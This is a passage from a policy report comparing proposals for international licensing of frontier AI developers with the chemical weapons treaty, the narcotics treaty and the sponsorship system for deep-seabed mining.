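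There is some evidence that trade pressure works. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) pooled 82 studies and found that the exceptions were trade and finance agreements and those with enforcement mechanisms. Trager and colleagues rely on this work, as does Llerena. Llerena points out that trade and finance treaties may look more effective because their results are easier to measure, and that Hoffman and colleagues urged caution about cause and effect.

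A closer precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' rules against money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. According to Trager and colleagues, 36 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2012 and 76 per cent in 2022. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. The figures suggest that governments will rewrite their laws to stay off such a list, but they don't show that companies behave differently.

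The trade restrictions would probably have to comply with World Trade Organization rules, although it isn't settled how far those rules cover AI. Trager and colleagues expect the restrictions to comply. The rules allow measures that are necessary for safety or for a state's essential security, and a measure based on an agreed international standard is easier to defend. A trade panel would still ask whether the restriction reduces the danger and whether a milder one would be enough.

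For countries without a frontier developer, certification offers access to the certified markets, and the inspection service makes regulation cheaper. Trager and colleagues also propose that an international body share safe AI technology. The governing board could reserve some seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology, and leave others for the remaining states. The reserved seats would change hands as countries caught up. Some states could start the scheme and admit others later, which would be faster but would make it less legitimate to those left out.

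The authors expect exporters to require a certificate before selling chips to a country, but a certificate would not guarantee sales, because governments restrict them for other reasons too. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft, although the paper does not represent their employers' views.

### International oversight of developers

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, published *Governance of Superintelligence* in May 2023. They expected the world to need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Any project above some level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect its systems, test them against safety standards, restrict their deployment and require audits. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. They wanted developers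 below the threshold to be free of licences and audits.

An authority that can restrict deployment has some of the power of a licensing body. But the three authors did not propose that companies must get the authority's permission before training. They also set no figure for the threshold and offered nothing specific to countries without a developer. They wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but said they did not yet know how to arrange this.

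The Pope and the UN Secretary-General were among those who raised the idea of an IAEA for AI in mid-2023. Belfield regrets that nobody then produced a developed version of it, and answers three of the criticisms it attracted:

- **Governments do not agree on the danger, as they did about nuclear energy in 1957.** Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence and that the main governments already see a security problem.
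- **AI is software, which inspectors cannot count as they count uranium.** He replies that training needs expensive machines and a great deal of electricity, both of which inspectors can monitor.
- **The IAEA has failed.** He replies that most assessments consider it remarkably successful.

His answer about software applies only to training. He accepts that the finished model is intangible, and an inspector who can see a data centre may have no way to detect a stolen copy.

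The agency Belfield proposes would deal with companies more directly than Trager and colleagues' organisation would. It would monitor projects, meaning firms and their computing clusters, at first through remote cryptographic checks and perhaps later by sending auditors to data centres. The national regulator would still decide whether to approve a training run.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and ends by proposing its own treaty. Above a compute threshold, the treaty would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, a power close to suspending a licence. Each institute belongs to a government, so the strength of this power would depend largely on whether the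 network could pause a training run in California over the American institute's objection.

None of these plans contains a full direct licence or a sponsored one, and detailed proposals for either seem to be rare, if any exist. The secrecy argument is probably part of the reason. Another reason is that governments with frontier developers would give foreigners a veto over their most valuable companies, and nobody has found much to offer those governments in return.

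### Plans that license nobody at the frontier

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would not license any company to build the most capable systems. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also restrict research that advances dangerous capabilities. People could keep using existing AI applications, and the ban would last until developers could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. The agreement mainly distinguishes between states that join and states that don't.

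*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* leaves more room for exceptions. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by the institute's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One clause presumes that AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the treaty's limits without explicit authorisation from the treaty's international agency. On a natural reading, the agency could authorise work that would otherwise break the limits. If so, the treaty would have a small privileged class after all, and somebody would have to decide whether a company could belong to it.

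Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler prohibition in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its main provision forbids developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power. This cap puts all states in one class, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A cap can also be combined with licensing. The brief from ControlAI, which Miotti leads, would license companies at one level and forbid superintelligence altogether.

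### Thresholds and benefits compared

| Proposal | Who gives permission | Who needs it | Threshold | What countries without a frontier developer get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llerena | National authorities, for models on an international list | Developers | Schedules based on risk | A voice in the organisation, and perhaps money for experts |
| ControlAI | National regulators | Developers, data centres, and firms that build on licensed models | 10^25 operations for training; 10^17 per second for data centres | Protection from other countries' unsafe systems |
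| Belfield | National regulators; an international agency certifies states | Developers, and states that import advanced chips | 10^26 operations, rising over time | Chips if certified, and help with skills and computing |
| Trager and colleagues | National regulators; an international organisation certifies states | Developers, data centres, and states that want to trade | For example, 10^24 operations or 1,000 chips | Market access, an inspection service and seats on the board |
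| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | An international authority could restrict deployment | Projects above the threshold | A level of capability or computing, without a figure | A public say in AI's limits, by a method not yet designed |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Nobody, above the limit | Not applicable | Ban above 10^24 operations; monitoring above 10^22 | Continued use of existing AI |
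| Miotti and Wasil | Nobody, above the cap | Not applicable | An agreed cap on computing | The same prohibition as everyone else |

Belfield estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The model would have needed a licence from ControlAI's regulator and from any government following Trager and colleagues' example, but it falls below Belfield's threshold. The institute's draft would have banned the training run. Because more models cross any fixed threshold each year, whoever revises the threshold would have to settle much of the dispute over who needs a licence. ControlAI gives this task to a national safety board, while Llerena's commission of governments would revise his schedules.

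None of these proposals would reserve a licence for a company from a country without a frontier developer, or give such a country a right to one. They offer these countries access, help and sometimes a vote. The most specific offers Belfield reports were not part of a treaty. Before the 2025 French AI summit, its head, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million international fund for AI in the public interest and a mechanism to finance computing in developing countries. Access to advanced chips may be worth more than either, but under Belfield's plan a country would have it only while the agency approved of its regulation.

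### Promises that companies have signed

Companies have also made commitments without a treaty or a licence. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies on when their systems would become too dangerous and what they would do at each level of risk. The companies came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included the Chinese developer Zhipu.

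Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Belfield suggests that an international monitor could begin with these promises because it could easily check whether a company has published its policy and, with more difficulty, whether the company's security meets that policy. Neither check would show whether the policy was strict enough. ControlAI would make the promises enforceable by requiring applicants for a training licence to submit plans that match them. A company whose plan fell short could lose permission to train.

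The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers fewer companies. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They include all five leading American developers and the main supplier of their chips, but no Chinese company. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

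Outside auditors would be a real addition to the Seoul commitments if they could publish unwelcome findings. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also creates no duties between governments, so a foreign state worried about an American model could not use it to bring a formal claim against Washington. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but if a company ignores its auditor, there will be no licence for that person to suspend.

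## How the chemical weapons and drug treaties reach private companies

Under Trump's accord, no law requires a licence, so there is none to suspend. Two older treaties require their member states to pass such laws. The CWC bans chemical weapons for all its members equally, and the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 restricts opium, morphine and similar drugs to medicine and science. Companies are not parties to either treaty. Governments issue the permits and an international body checks the governments' reports, so both treaties are examples of national licensing under treaty rules.

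### From a state's promise to a company's duty

Article VII of the CWC, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state party to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the state itself, and to make breaches a crime. The state must also apply this law to its citizens abroad, but that duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. If a company opens a plant in another country, that country has the duty to police the company. An AI treaty that copied the clause would leave the policing of a developer's overseas data centres mainly to the governments hosting them.

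Each state must also set up a National Authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The controls then work in four steps:

1. Companies report to the National Authority what they make and trade. A checklist that the OPCW wrote for legislators treats this as a compulsory part of national law.
2. The National Authority combines the reports into the annual declarations that Article VI requires. It has 90 days after the end of each year to declare past activity, and it must declare some planned activity before the year begins.
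3. The OPCW chooses sites from the declarations and sends its own inspectors.
4. The owner has to let them in, because national law says so.

In Britain the National Authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and collects information from about 350 organisations a year, including universities. British law requires them to give OPCW inspectors access, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

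The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry uses them. UK government guidance (2016) describes Schedule 1 chemicals as having a history as weapons and little or no other use. Inspectors may visit any declared facility that produces them. For other chemicals, a plant must exceed a yearly tonnage before inspectors may visit, and India's National Authority (NACWC) lists the thresholds. The OPCW's annual report (2025) gives the numbers of sites.

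| Category | Typical contents | Yearly amount that opens a site to inspection | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve and blister agents | Any declared production | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry often makes in bulk | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
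| Other plants | Organic chemicals on no schedule | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

At that pace, the OPCW would visit a Schedule 1 facility every two or three years and a plant in the last category about once in 32 years. It inspected 241 industrial sites a year from 2015 to 2019, 82 in 2020, and 200 in 2024.

In 200 inspections in 2024, inspectors found nothing that the OPCW classed as an uncertainty, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended that governments add information to their declarations. The trade figures are worse, with discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold that governments declared for 2023. Careless paperwork could explain most of these discrepancies, but a real diversion could go unnoticed among the errors.

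Any state party to the convention can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory to search for hidden plants. No state party requested one in 2024.

National laws also have gaps. By the end of 2024, 128 of the 193 state parties had reported laws covering everything the OPCW counts as an initial measure, 36 had reported laws covering part of it, and 29 had reported nothing. Many of the 29 probably have little chemical industry. The same gap would matter more for AI, because a developer could put a data centre in a country without the necessary law more easily than a chemical company could move a plant and its suppliers.

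### One tonne, and the state's approval

The convention allows limited production even of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical attack. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits each state party to holding one tonne at any time and acquiring one tonne in a year. These limits cover the whole country, including its companies, universities and army.

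| Where production may happen | Limit | Permitted purposes | Approval by the state | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single small-scale facility | One per country, with reaction vessels of at most 100 litres | All four | Required | Yes |
| One further facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | Protection | Required | Yes |
| Other facilities | 10 kg a year each | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Required | Yes |
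| Laboratories | Less than 100 g a year each | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Not required by the convention | No |

The state approves each facility, and the OPCW has no vote on whether the country needs it. But at least 180 days before a new facility opens, the government must send the OPCW the facility's location, equipment and diagrams. It must also sign an agreement on how inspections will work before the facility opens. Inspectors can then visit and install monitoring instruments. A state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another state party, usually with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on.

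By the end of March, 24 states had declared plans for such facilities in 2026, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). They include the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Iran, Pakistan, Serbia, Singapore and South Africa. Germany and Russia are not on the list. The list does not follow military rank, and a state can join it by approving a facility of its own.

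Companies encounter the system as ordinary licensing. In 2025, Britain licensed 11 organisations to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals, and only two of them could produce any. Licence holders must report their production and use every year, which helps the government keep the national total under a tonne. Australia's chemical weapons law lets officials attach conditions to a permit, vary it or revoke it, and provides a procedure for reviewing their decisions (Australian Government, 2014).

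### Why the chemical industry accepted inspection

The chemical weapons ban took almost no business from chemical companies, because nerve agent had no civilian market. The companies also had a reputation to repair, because in the 1980s Western firms had sold Iraq ingredients and equipment that it used to make chemical weapons. Governments responded with export controls that differed from country to country. A treaty offered uniform rules and a way for honest companies to prove what they were doing.

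The chemical industry also helped write the rules. Its trade associations advised the negotiators, and companies hosted trial inspections, which gave them a chance to protect trade secrets. The final convention included a separate annex on confidentiality.

Trade was another reason to join. From the start, state parties could not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to countries outside the convention, and in 2000 the ban extended to Schedule 2. American manufacturers would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out, so they lobbied the Senate, which approved the convention in April 1997, days before it took effect. The pressure was weaker for the bulk chemicals in Schedule 3, and seven state parties still declared exports of them to three non-member countries in their returns for 2023.

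Trager and colleagues want to use the same kind of trade pressure for AI, and it might work. The other reasons apply less well to AI. A frontier developer would have to accept limits on its main product, and inspection would expose its trade secrets. The pharmaceutical industry may be a closer comparison. It feared losing its secrets when governments tried to add inspections to the biological weapons convention. American drug companies resisted the plan, and the United States rejected it in 2001.

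### Licences and yearly estimates for opioids

The drug treaties could not ban narcotics completely because the drugs have medical uses. The preamble to the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961) calls the medical use of narcotics "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering" and recognises a need to ensure their supply. The convention kept the approach of the League of Nations drug treaties, which the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* describes as indirect control. International bodies deal with national governments, which in turn deal with the people and businesses that handle drugs.

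Article 29, as reprinted in UNODC's *The International Drug Control Conventions*, requires states to license anyone who manufactures the drugs, except state enterprises, and to license the premises. Licensed manufacturers also need periodic permits stating which drugs they may make and how much. The law published by the Australian Government (1967) provides for both the manufacturer's licence, in section 9, and the permit, in section 11. A company could therefore keep its licence and still have to stop production when its permit ran out.

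The amounts come from each government's annual estimates of how much of each drug it will need, which it sends to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 experts who do not represent their governments. Article 21 uses these figures to limit how much a country may make and import. Suppose a country expects its patients to use 400 kg of morphine, its factories to convert 2,000 kg into codeine, and its warehouses to add 100 kg to their stocks, and it exports 600 kg. It may make and import up to 3,100 kg in total. If it imports 500 kg, its manufacturers may make 2,600 kg, which the government divides among them through permits.

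The Board examines the estimates and can ask for explanations. It can amend a figure only if the government agrees, but it can publish its own if they cannot reach agreement. It also sets estimates for governments that send none, including those outside the treaty, so the system reaches beyond its members, which numbered 184 of 210 countries and territories in August 2005 according to a training text by the INCB (2005). When a country imports too much of a drug, the Board can notify the others, which must then stop most exports of that drug to it. For more serious failures it can recommend an embargo, but it cannot fine a company or cancel a licence.

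The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose members are governments, decides which substances the drug treaty covers, with advice from the World Health Organization. Llerena's plan for AI also pairs an international list with national permits, but it has no equivalent of the drug treaty's estimates.

### Who supplies the legal market, and who gets the medicine

Like the NPT, the Single Convention has a cut-off date. Under Article 24, a country that exported its own opium during the ten years before 1 January 1961 may go on exporting it, while a newcomer must notify the international bodies and, for more than five tonnes a year, submit its plans to the UN's Economic and Social Council. India remained the main legal exporter of opium. Other countries avoided the restriction by extracting morphine from dried poppy plants (poppy straw), and Australia, Turkey, France, Spain and Hungary became large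 producers. Since 1981, American import rules have reserved at least 80 per cent of the country's market in narcotic raw materials for India and Turkey.

Few companies process the crop. The best-known have been Macfarlan Smith in Britain, Francopia in France, Alcaliber in Spain, Tasmanian Alkaloids in Australia, and Mallinckrodt and Noramco in the United States. Several have changed owners, but the industry is still concentrated in rich countries. Although the treaty did not choose these firms, they had an advantage because government licences, security costs and limited permits make it hard for a new manufacturer to start.

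Access to the medicines is extremely unequal. In 2017, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* reported that the world distributed almost 300 tonnes of opioid painkillers a year, measured in morphine equivalent, and that low-income countries received about 0.1 tonnes of that. It estimated that the missing medicine would cost only about $145 million a year at the lowest prices rich countries paid.

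Under the treaty, any government, rich or poor, can raise its estimate, and the Board is supposed to help ensure that enough is available. But many poor countries request and receive little because they have few doctors who may prescribe opioids, strict laws that discourage those doctors from doing so, and officials more worried about addiction than untreated pain. An AI treaty with the same open procedure could have the same result, since a country without engineers or reliable electricity would have no use for a quota of computing power.

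### What carries over to AI

The CWC shows that a treaty can impose the same ban on all its member states and still permit a short list of producers, in this case 28 facilities in 24 countries. Singapore and the United States have the same one-tonne ceiling.

An AI treaty built on this model might ban training above a threshold everywhere except at one site per country, which the government would approve, declare six months ahead and open to foreign inspectors. Each country would have the same ceiling on computing, but that ceiling would be hard to set. The chemical weapons treaty's one-tonne limit works for every country because none needs more nerve agent than that to test gas masks and antidotes. The leading American developers use far more computing than most countries could, so a ceiling high enough for them would make no practical difference to anyone else, and one that most countries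 could reach would stop them.

The drug treaty avoids this problem by letting ceilings vary with need. But each government estimates its own need, and under a similar AI treaty the US and Chinese governments would presumably estimate whatever their companies had asked for.

The analogy also fails because AI models are easy to copy. Both treaties rely on counting quantities, and an inspector can weigh a stock to see whether any is missing. A model's trained parameters are a computer file that can be copied at almost no cost, and theft leaves the original in place. A limit on training can restrict how many new models developers make, but not how many copies of each one people run. One licensed developer could supply the whole world, so a country without a producer would not face the kind of physical shortage it may face with morphine, but it would still depend on the supplier's terms.

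Existing inspectors cannot take on the work either. The OPCW has discussed AI with scientists and governments since 2024, and in March 2026 it published a report warning that AI tools could make harmful chemicals easier to design. But Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its safety tests or consult the organisation before releasing a model. He notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised for their own specialists in chemical and other weapons, who have no duty to share their findings with international bodies.

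The OPCW has no direct power over chemical companies and relies on national laws to give its inspectors access. Sofi wants AI companies to be required to disclose their tests for weapons-related risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. If that body were the OPCW, states would have to promise one another to require the disclosure and then pass laws that do so.

The largest difference is in what the licence allows. A laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent is much less dangerous than an army with thousands of tonnes, so permitting small amounts leaves most of the ban intact. A frontier AI licence would permit the dangerous activity itself, so a licensed developer could cause harm without diverting anything to a forbidden use.

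Opioids are a better comparison because the legal product is dangerous. The American opioid epidemic began largely with prescription drugs from licensed manufacturers. The US government let them make several times as much oxycodone in 2013 as in 2002, while overdose deaths were rising. Purdue Pharma, which sold the drug as OxyContin, pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2020, as an affiliate had done in 2007. Regulators knew which companies were making the drug and how much, but the government that issued the permits also decided how much was needed.

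## Deep-seabed mining, where an international body contracts with companies

Companies that want to explore the deep ocean floor sign contracts with an international body, the International Seabed Authority, and each needs a state to sponsor it. This makes the arrangement the closest working model of a sponsored licence. By contrast, governments issue the permits under the chemical weapons and drug treaties, so a company never applies to the OPCW or the International Narcotics Control Board.

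Mining companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie loose on the seabed and contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The largest known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, which lies between Hawaii and Mexico, outside any country's waters. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area" and declares it the common heritage of mankind. Under Article 137, in the United Nations' *Part XI. The Area*, nobody may acquire rights to its minerals except through the convention, and rights claimed any other way are not recognized. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, runs the system for about 170 members.

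### Who may apply, and why a state must sponsor them

Article 153 lets the Authority mine through a company of its own, called the Enterprise. It also admits member states, state enterprises, and private people or companies that have a member's nationality or are under the effective control of a member or its nationals. An application from a company goes through five steps:

1. The company gets the sponsorship of the state whose nationality it has. If another member or its nationals effectively control the company, that second state must sponsor it too.
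2. It submits a plan of work, shows that it has the money and skill to carry it out, and promises in writing to accept the Authority's rules and control.
3. The Legal and Technical Commission, a panel of experts, reviews the plan.
4. The Council, made up of 36 member states, decides.
5. The Authority and the company sign a contract, which gives the company the exclusive right to explore the site for 15 years.

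The Council cannot easily reject a plan that the commission has recommended. Since 1994, rejection has required a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the Council's four voting groups. One group consists of four states with the largest investments in seabed mining, so two of those four can block a rejection. If the Council doesn't decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan is approved automatically.

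The Authority may inspect any installation in the Area. It can change, suspend or end a contract only on grounds fixed in the convention.

The convention binds states, so a mining company needs a state to sponsor it. Annex III of the convention, which sets the conditions for contracts, requires the sponsor to ensure through its own legal system that the company complies with its contract and the convention. The sponsor is not liable for damage the company causes if the sponsor had adopted laws and taken measures reasonably appropriate for securing compliance. The company thus answers to the Authority under its contract and to its sponsor under national law, while the sponsor answers to the other members under the convention.

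### Half of every site, and a limit on monopoly

An applicant for an ordinary site must propose an area big enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data for both. The Authority then chooses one part to keep, and the company explores the other. This gives the applicant a reason to divide the area evenly, since it could be left with the poorer part.

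The Authority's half becomes a reserved area, which the Enterprise may mine alone or with partners. If the Enterprise declines, a developing state can apply, as can a company sponsored by a developing state and effectively controlled by that state or another developing state. The International Seabed Authority's *Status of Exploration Activities in the Area* (2024) describes the purpose as equity for developing countries in access to seabed minerals.

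Annex III also limits how much seabed one state can sponsor for nodule mining. Suppose a state already sponsors a nodule site of 75,000 square kilometres, and another company asks it to sponsor an application for an adjacent area with two halves of 75,000 each. The state can sponsor at most 30 per cent of a 400,000-square-kilometre circle around the centre of one half, or 120,000. The existing site and either new half total 150,000, so the Authority should refuse the application unless it finds that approval would not let the state monopolise the Area or shut others out. A second limit stops any state from sponsoring nodule sites on more than 2 per cent of the seabed open to ordinary applications.

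The clause counts sites by sponsoring state, not by owner, so a corporation with subsidiaries in four countries has four allowances. It also doesn't cover reserved areas. The drafters seem to have been worried about powerful states, and either didn't foresee or didn't mind that several weak states might sponsor the same company.

### What the 1994 Agreement removed

The United States and other industrial countries refused to accept the 1982 terms for mining, and governments renegotiated them in the early 1990s. The resolution that adopted the new terms, published with the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), attributes the change to "a growing reliance on market principles".

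| Subject | Terms of 1982 | Terms since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the Enterprise | Member states had to fund its first mine | They owe it nothing, and it must start through joint ventures |
| Technology | Contractors had to supply the Enterprise, or a developing state working a reserved area, with their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equivalent elsewhere | The Enterprise and developing states look for it on the open market, and the Authority can ask contractors to help |
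| Output | A ceiling on nickel production for up to 25 years, with a share kept for the Enterprise | No ceiling |
| Reserved areas | For the Enterprise or developing states | The same, but the contractor that gave up the area has first refusal on any joint venture with the Enterprise there |

A contractor can apply for the half it surrendered if the Enterprise has not used it after 15 years, but it must offer the Enterprise a partnership. The Enterprise still has no mine, and officials in the Authority's secretariat do its administrative work.

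The agreement preserved poorer states' right to half the seabed sites but took away the money and technology that would have helped them use it, though they could still find a foreign company with both. The changes also failed to bring in the United States, whose objections had done most to cause them, because the Senate has never approved the convention.

### Who holds the contracts

The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 contracts in force on 31 January 2026, with 19 for nodules, eight for sulphide deposits and four for metal-rich crusts. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) puts the number of contractors at 21. All the contracts are for exploration. The Authority has been drafting rules for commercial mining since 2014 and has not finished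 them.

| Sponsor or contracting state | Contracts each | In reserved areas |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | 1 |
| India, Russia, South Korea | 3 | 0 |
| Britain, France, Germany, Japan | 2 | 0 |
| Belgium, Poland | 1 | 0 |
| Cook Islands, Jamaica, Kiribati, Nauru, Singapore, Tonga | 1 | 1 |
| Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechia, Poland, Russia and Slovakia jointly | 1 | 0 |

Four governments (India, Poland, Russia and South Korea) hold nine of the contracts in their own names and need no sponsor. State research agencies and state-owned companies hold most of the others, and private companies entered the field only in 2010, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Exploration Contracts*. By a rough count, mainly privately owned companies now hold seven.

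No African country sponsors a contractor, and Brazil's geological survey gave up its contract in 2021. China, which has the most contracts, counts as a developing state under these rules, so it also has a reserved area. The list of contractors mixes rich and poor countries much more than any list of frontier AI developers would. But it shows who holds the right to explore, and in several cases the contractor's owner is on a different continent from its sponsor.

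A state's tie to the company it sponsors can be loose. Britain remained the sponsor of two contracts while control of them passed through three corporate groups. UK Seabed Resources, which holds the contracts, began as a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, and later passed to Loke Marine Minerals, a Norwegian company that went bankrupt. Glomar Minerals then took over Loke's assets, including control of both contracts. The Authority asked for an update in October 2025, and the following month the British government confirmed that it would continue to sponsor the company. An AI treaty that licensed companies would have to cover takeovers explicitly, because a laboratory can change owners quickly.

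### Nauru, Tonga and The Metals Company

In 2008 two companies with ties to Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian firm, applied for reserved areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people and no mining fleet, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsored Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML). Nauru then began to worry that a serious accident could leave it owing more than it had. At its prompting, the Authority's Council asked for advice from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg.

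The judges answered unanimously in February 2011 that a sponsor has a duty of due diligence, meaning that it must do its best to make the company comply but doesn't have to guarantee compliance. The state needs laws and officials who enforce them, not just a contract with the company. It also has some duties of its own, such as following a precautionary approach to environmental harm. Under the opinion, damage could go uncompensated if the sponsor had been careful and the company couldn't pay, and the judges suggested that the Authority might set up a trust fund for such cases.

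Nauru had hoped that developing countries might have lighter duties. The judges allowed some difference in how strictly a poorer state must apply the precautionary approach but otherwise held rich and poor sponsors to the same standard. They reasoned that if poor countries had easier rules, companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries there to benefit from them. The spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", they warned, would endanger the uniform application of the highest environmental standards. The phrase recalls flags of convenience in shipping, where owners register vessels in countries with few requirements.

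NORI got its contract in July 2011 and TOML in January 2012. Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* puts each contract area at about 75,000 square kilometres, larger than Ireland. Tonga passed its seabed minerals law only in 2014 and Nauru in 2015, so both sponsored companies for years before they had the kind of legislation the judges had described.

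DeepGreen, another Canadian company, took over NORI and in 2020 bought TOML after Nautilus collapsed. It also had an agreement to provide services to Marawa, the contractor that Kiribati sponsors. In 2021 it listed on Nasdaq as The Metals Company. By then it had access to three reserved areas, each with a different sponsor. The two areas it owned outright came to about 150,000 square kilometres, more than the anti-monopoly clause would normally let one state hold in a cluster of ordinary sites. The clause didn't apply because they were reserved areas and each had its own sponsor.

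Whether this was lawful depends on what "control" means. Annex III opens reserved areas to companies that a developing state effectively controls, and one might doubt that Nauru controls a Canadian corporation's subsidiary. If control depended on ownership, Canada, which has also joined the convention, should have been a second sponsor. In practice, the Authority has understood control to mean legal authority over a company registered in the country, not ownership of its shares. Under that interpretation, sponsorship is easy to arrange, and the hypothetical AI company Calder could have applied through an Emirati subsidiary without asking the US government.

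*Deep Trouble*, a Greenpeace report, describes the arrangements with Nauru, Tonga and Kiribati as a way for DeepGreen to gain contracts through companies that only seemed local. It adds that subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin and of the Belgian dredging group DEME had sought similar deals with small island states. Greenpeace opposes all deep-sea mining, but the ownership of NORI and TOML is not in dispute.

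The Metals Company promised its sponsors a yearly fee, a payment for each tonne of nodules mined, training and jobs. Press reports put Tonga's payment at about $2 a tonne, well under one per cent of the company's estimate of the metals' value. At that rate, the 12 million wet tonnes a year that the company hopes to reach would bring a sponsor roughly $24 million a year. That would matter a good deal in Nauru, but it is a small share for the state whose status made the reserved area available. Neither sponsor will receive the per-tonne payment until mining begins.

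Nauru also helped the company by triggering a deadline for the mining rules, which no private firm could have done alone. Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose national intends to apply for a mining contract can require the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the application. Nauru made this request in 2021. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline, and the Authority's members disagreed about what should follow.

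### The application to Washington

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling American agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Within days, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, a 1980 statute that Congress had meant as a stopgap while governments negotiated the convention. Only American citizens and companies can get permits under the act. The Metals Company met this requirement through a subsidiary registered in the United States, just as it had used subsidiaries registered in Nauru and Tonga to qualify as a company of those countries.

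NOAA published new rules on 21 January 2026 that let a company apply for exploration and mining at the same time. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the company filed again the next day and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Part of that area overlaps the sites that NORI and TOML hold under contract with the Authority. In May NOAA found that the application met the requirements to go forward. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences in the same zone.

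Progress since then has been slower than the company hoped. On 30 September conservation groups sued over NOAA's approval of an exploration application from the company, alleging that the agency had withheld documents the public needed to comment (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The mining application drew more than 1,600 comments. NOAA then moved its decision on whether to certify that application from the end of October to mid-December (The Metals Company, *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update*, 2026). Certification would mean that the agency considers the company capable and its plan lawful. The permit would come later, and the company expects it before the last quarter of 2027. The company's shares rose 13 per cent on the morning it announced the December date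 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

The Authority couldn't act against the American subsidiary, which has no contract with it, but it opened an inquiry into whether NORI and TOML had broken their contracts, which require them to comply with the convention. Both companies sued the Authority. Their cases were the first between a contractor and the Authority to reach the Seabed Disputes Chamber, and *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes them as the first judicial examination of the legal limits on the Authority's discretion.

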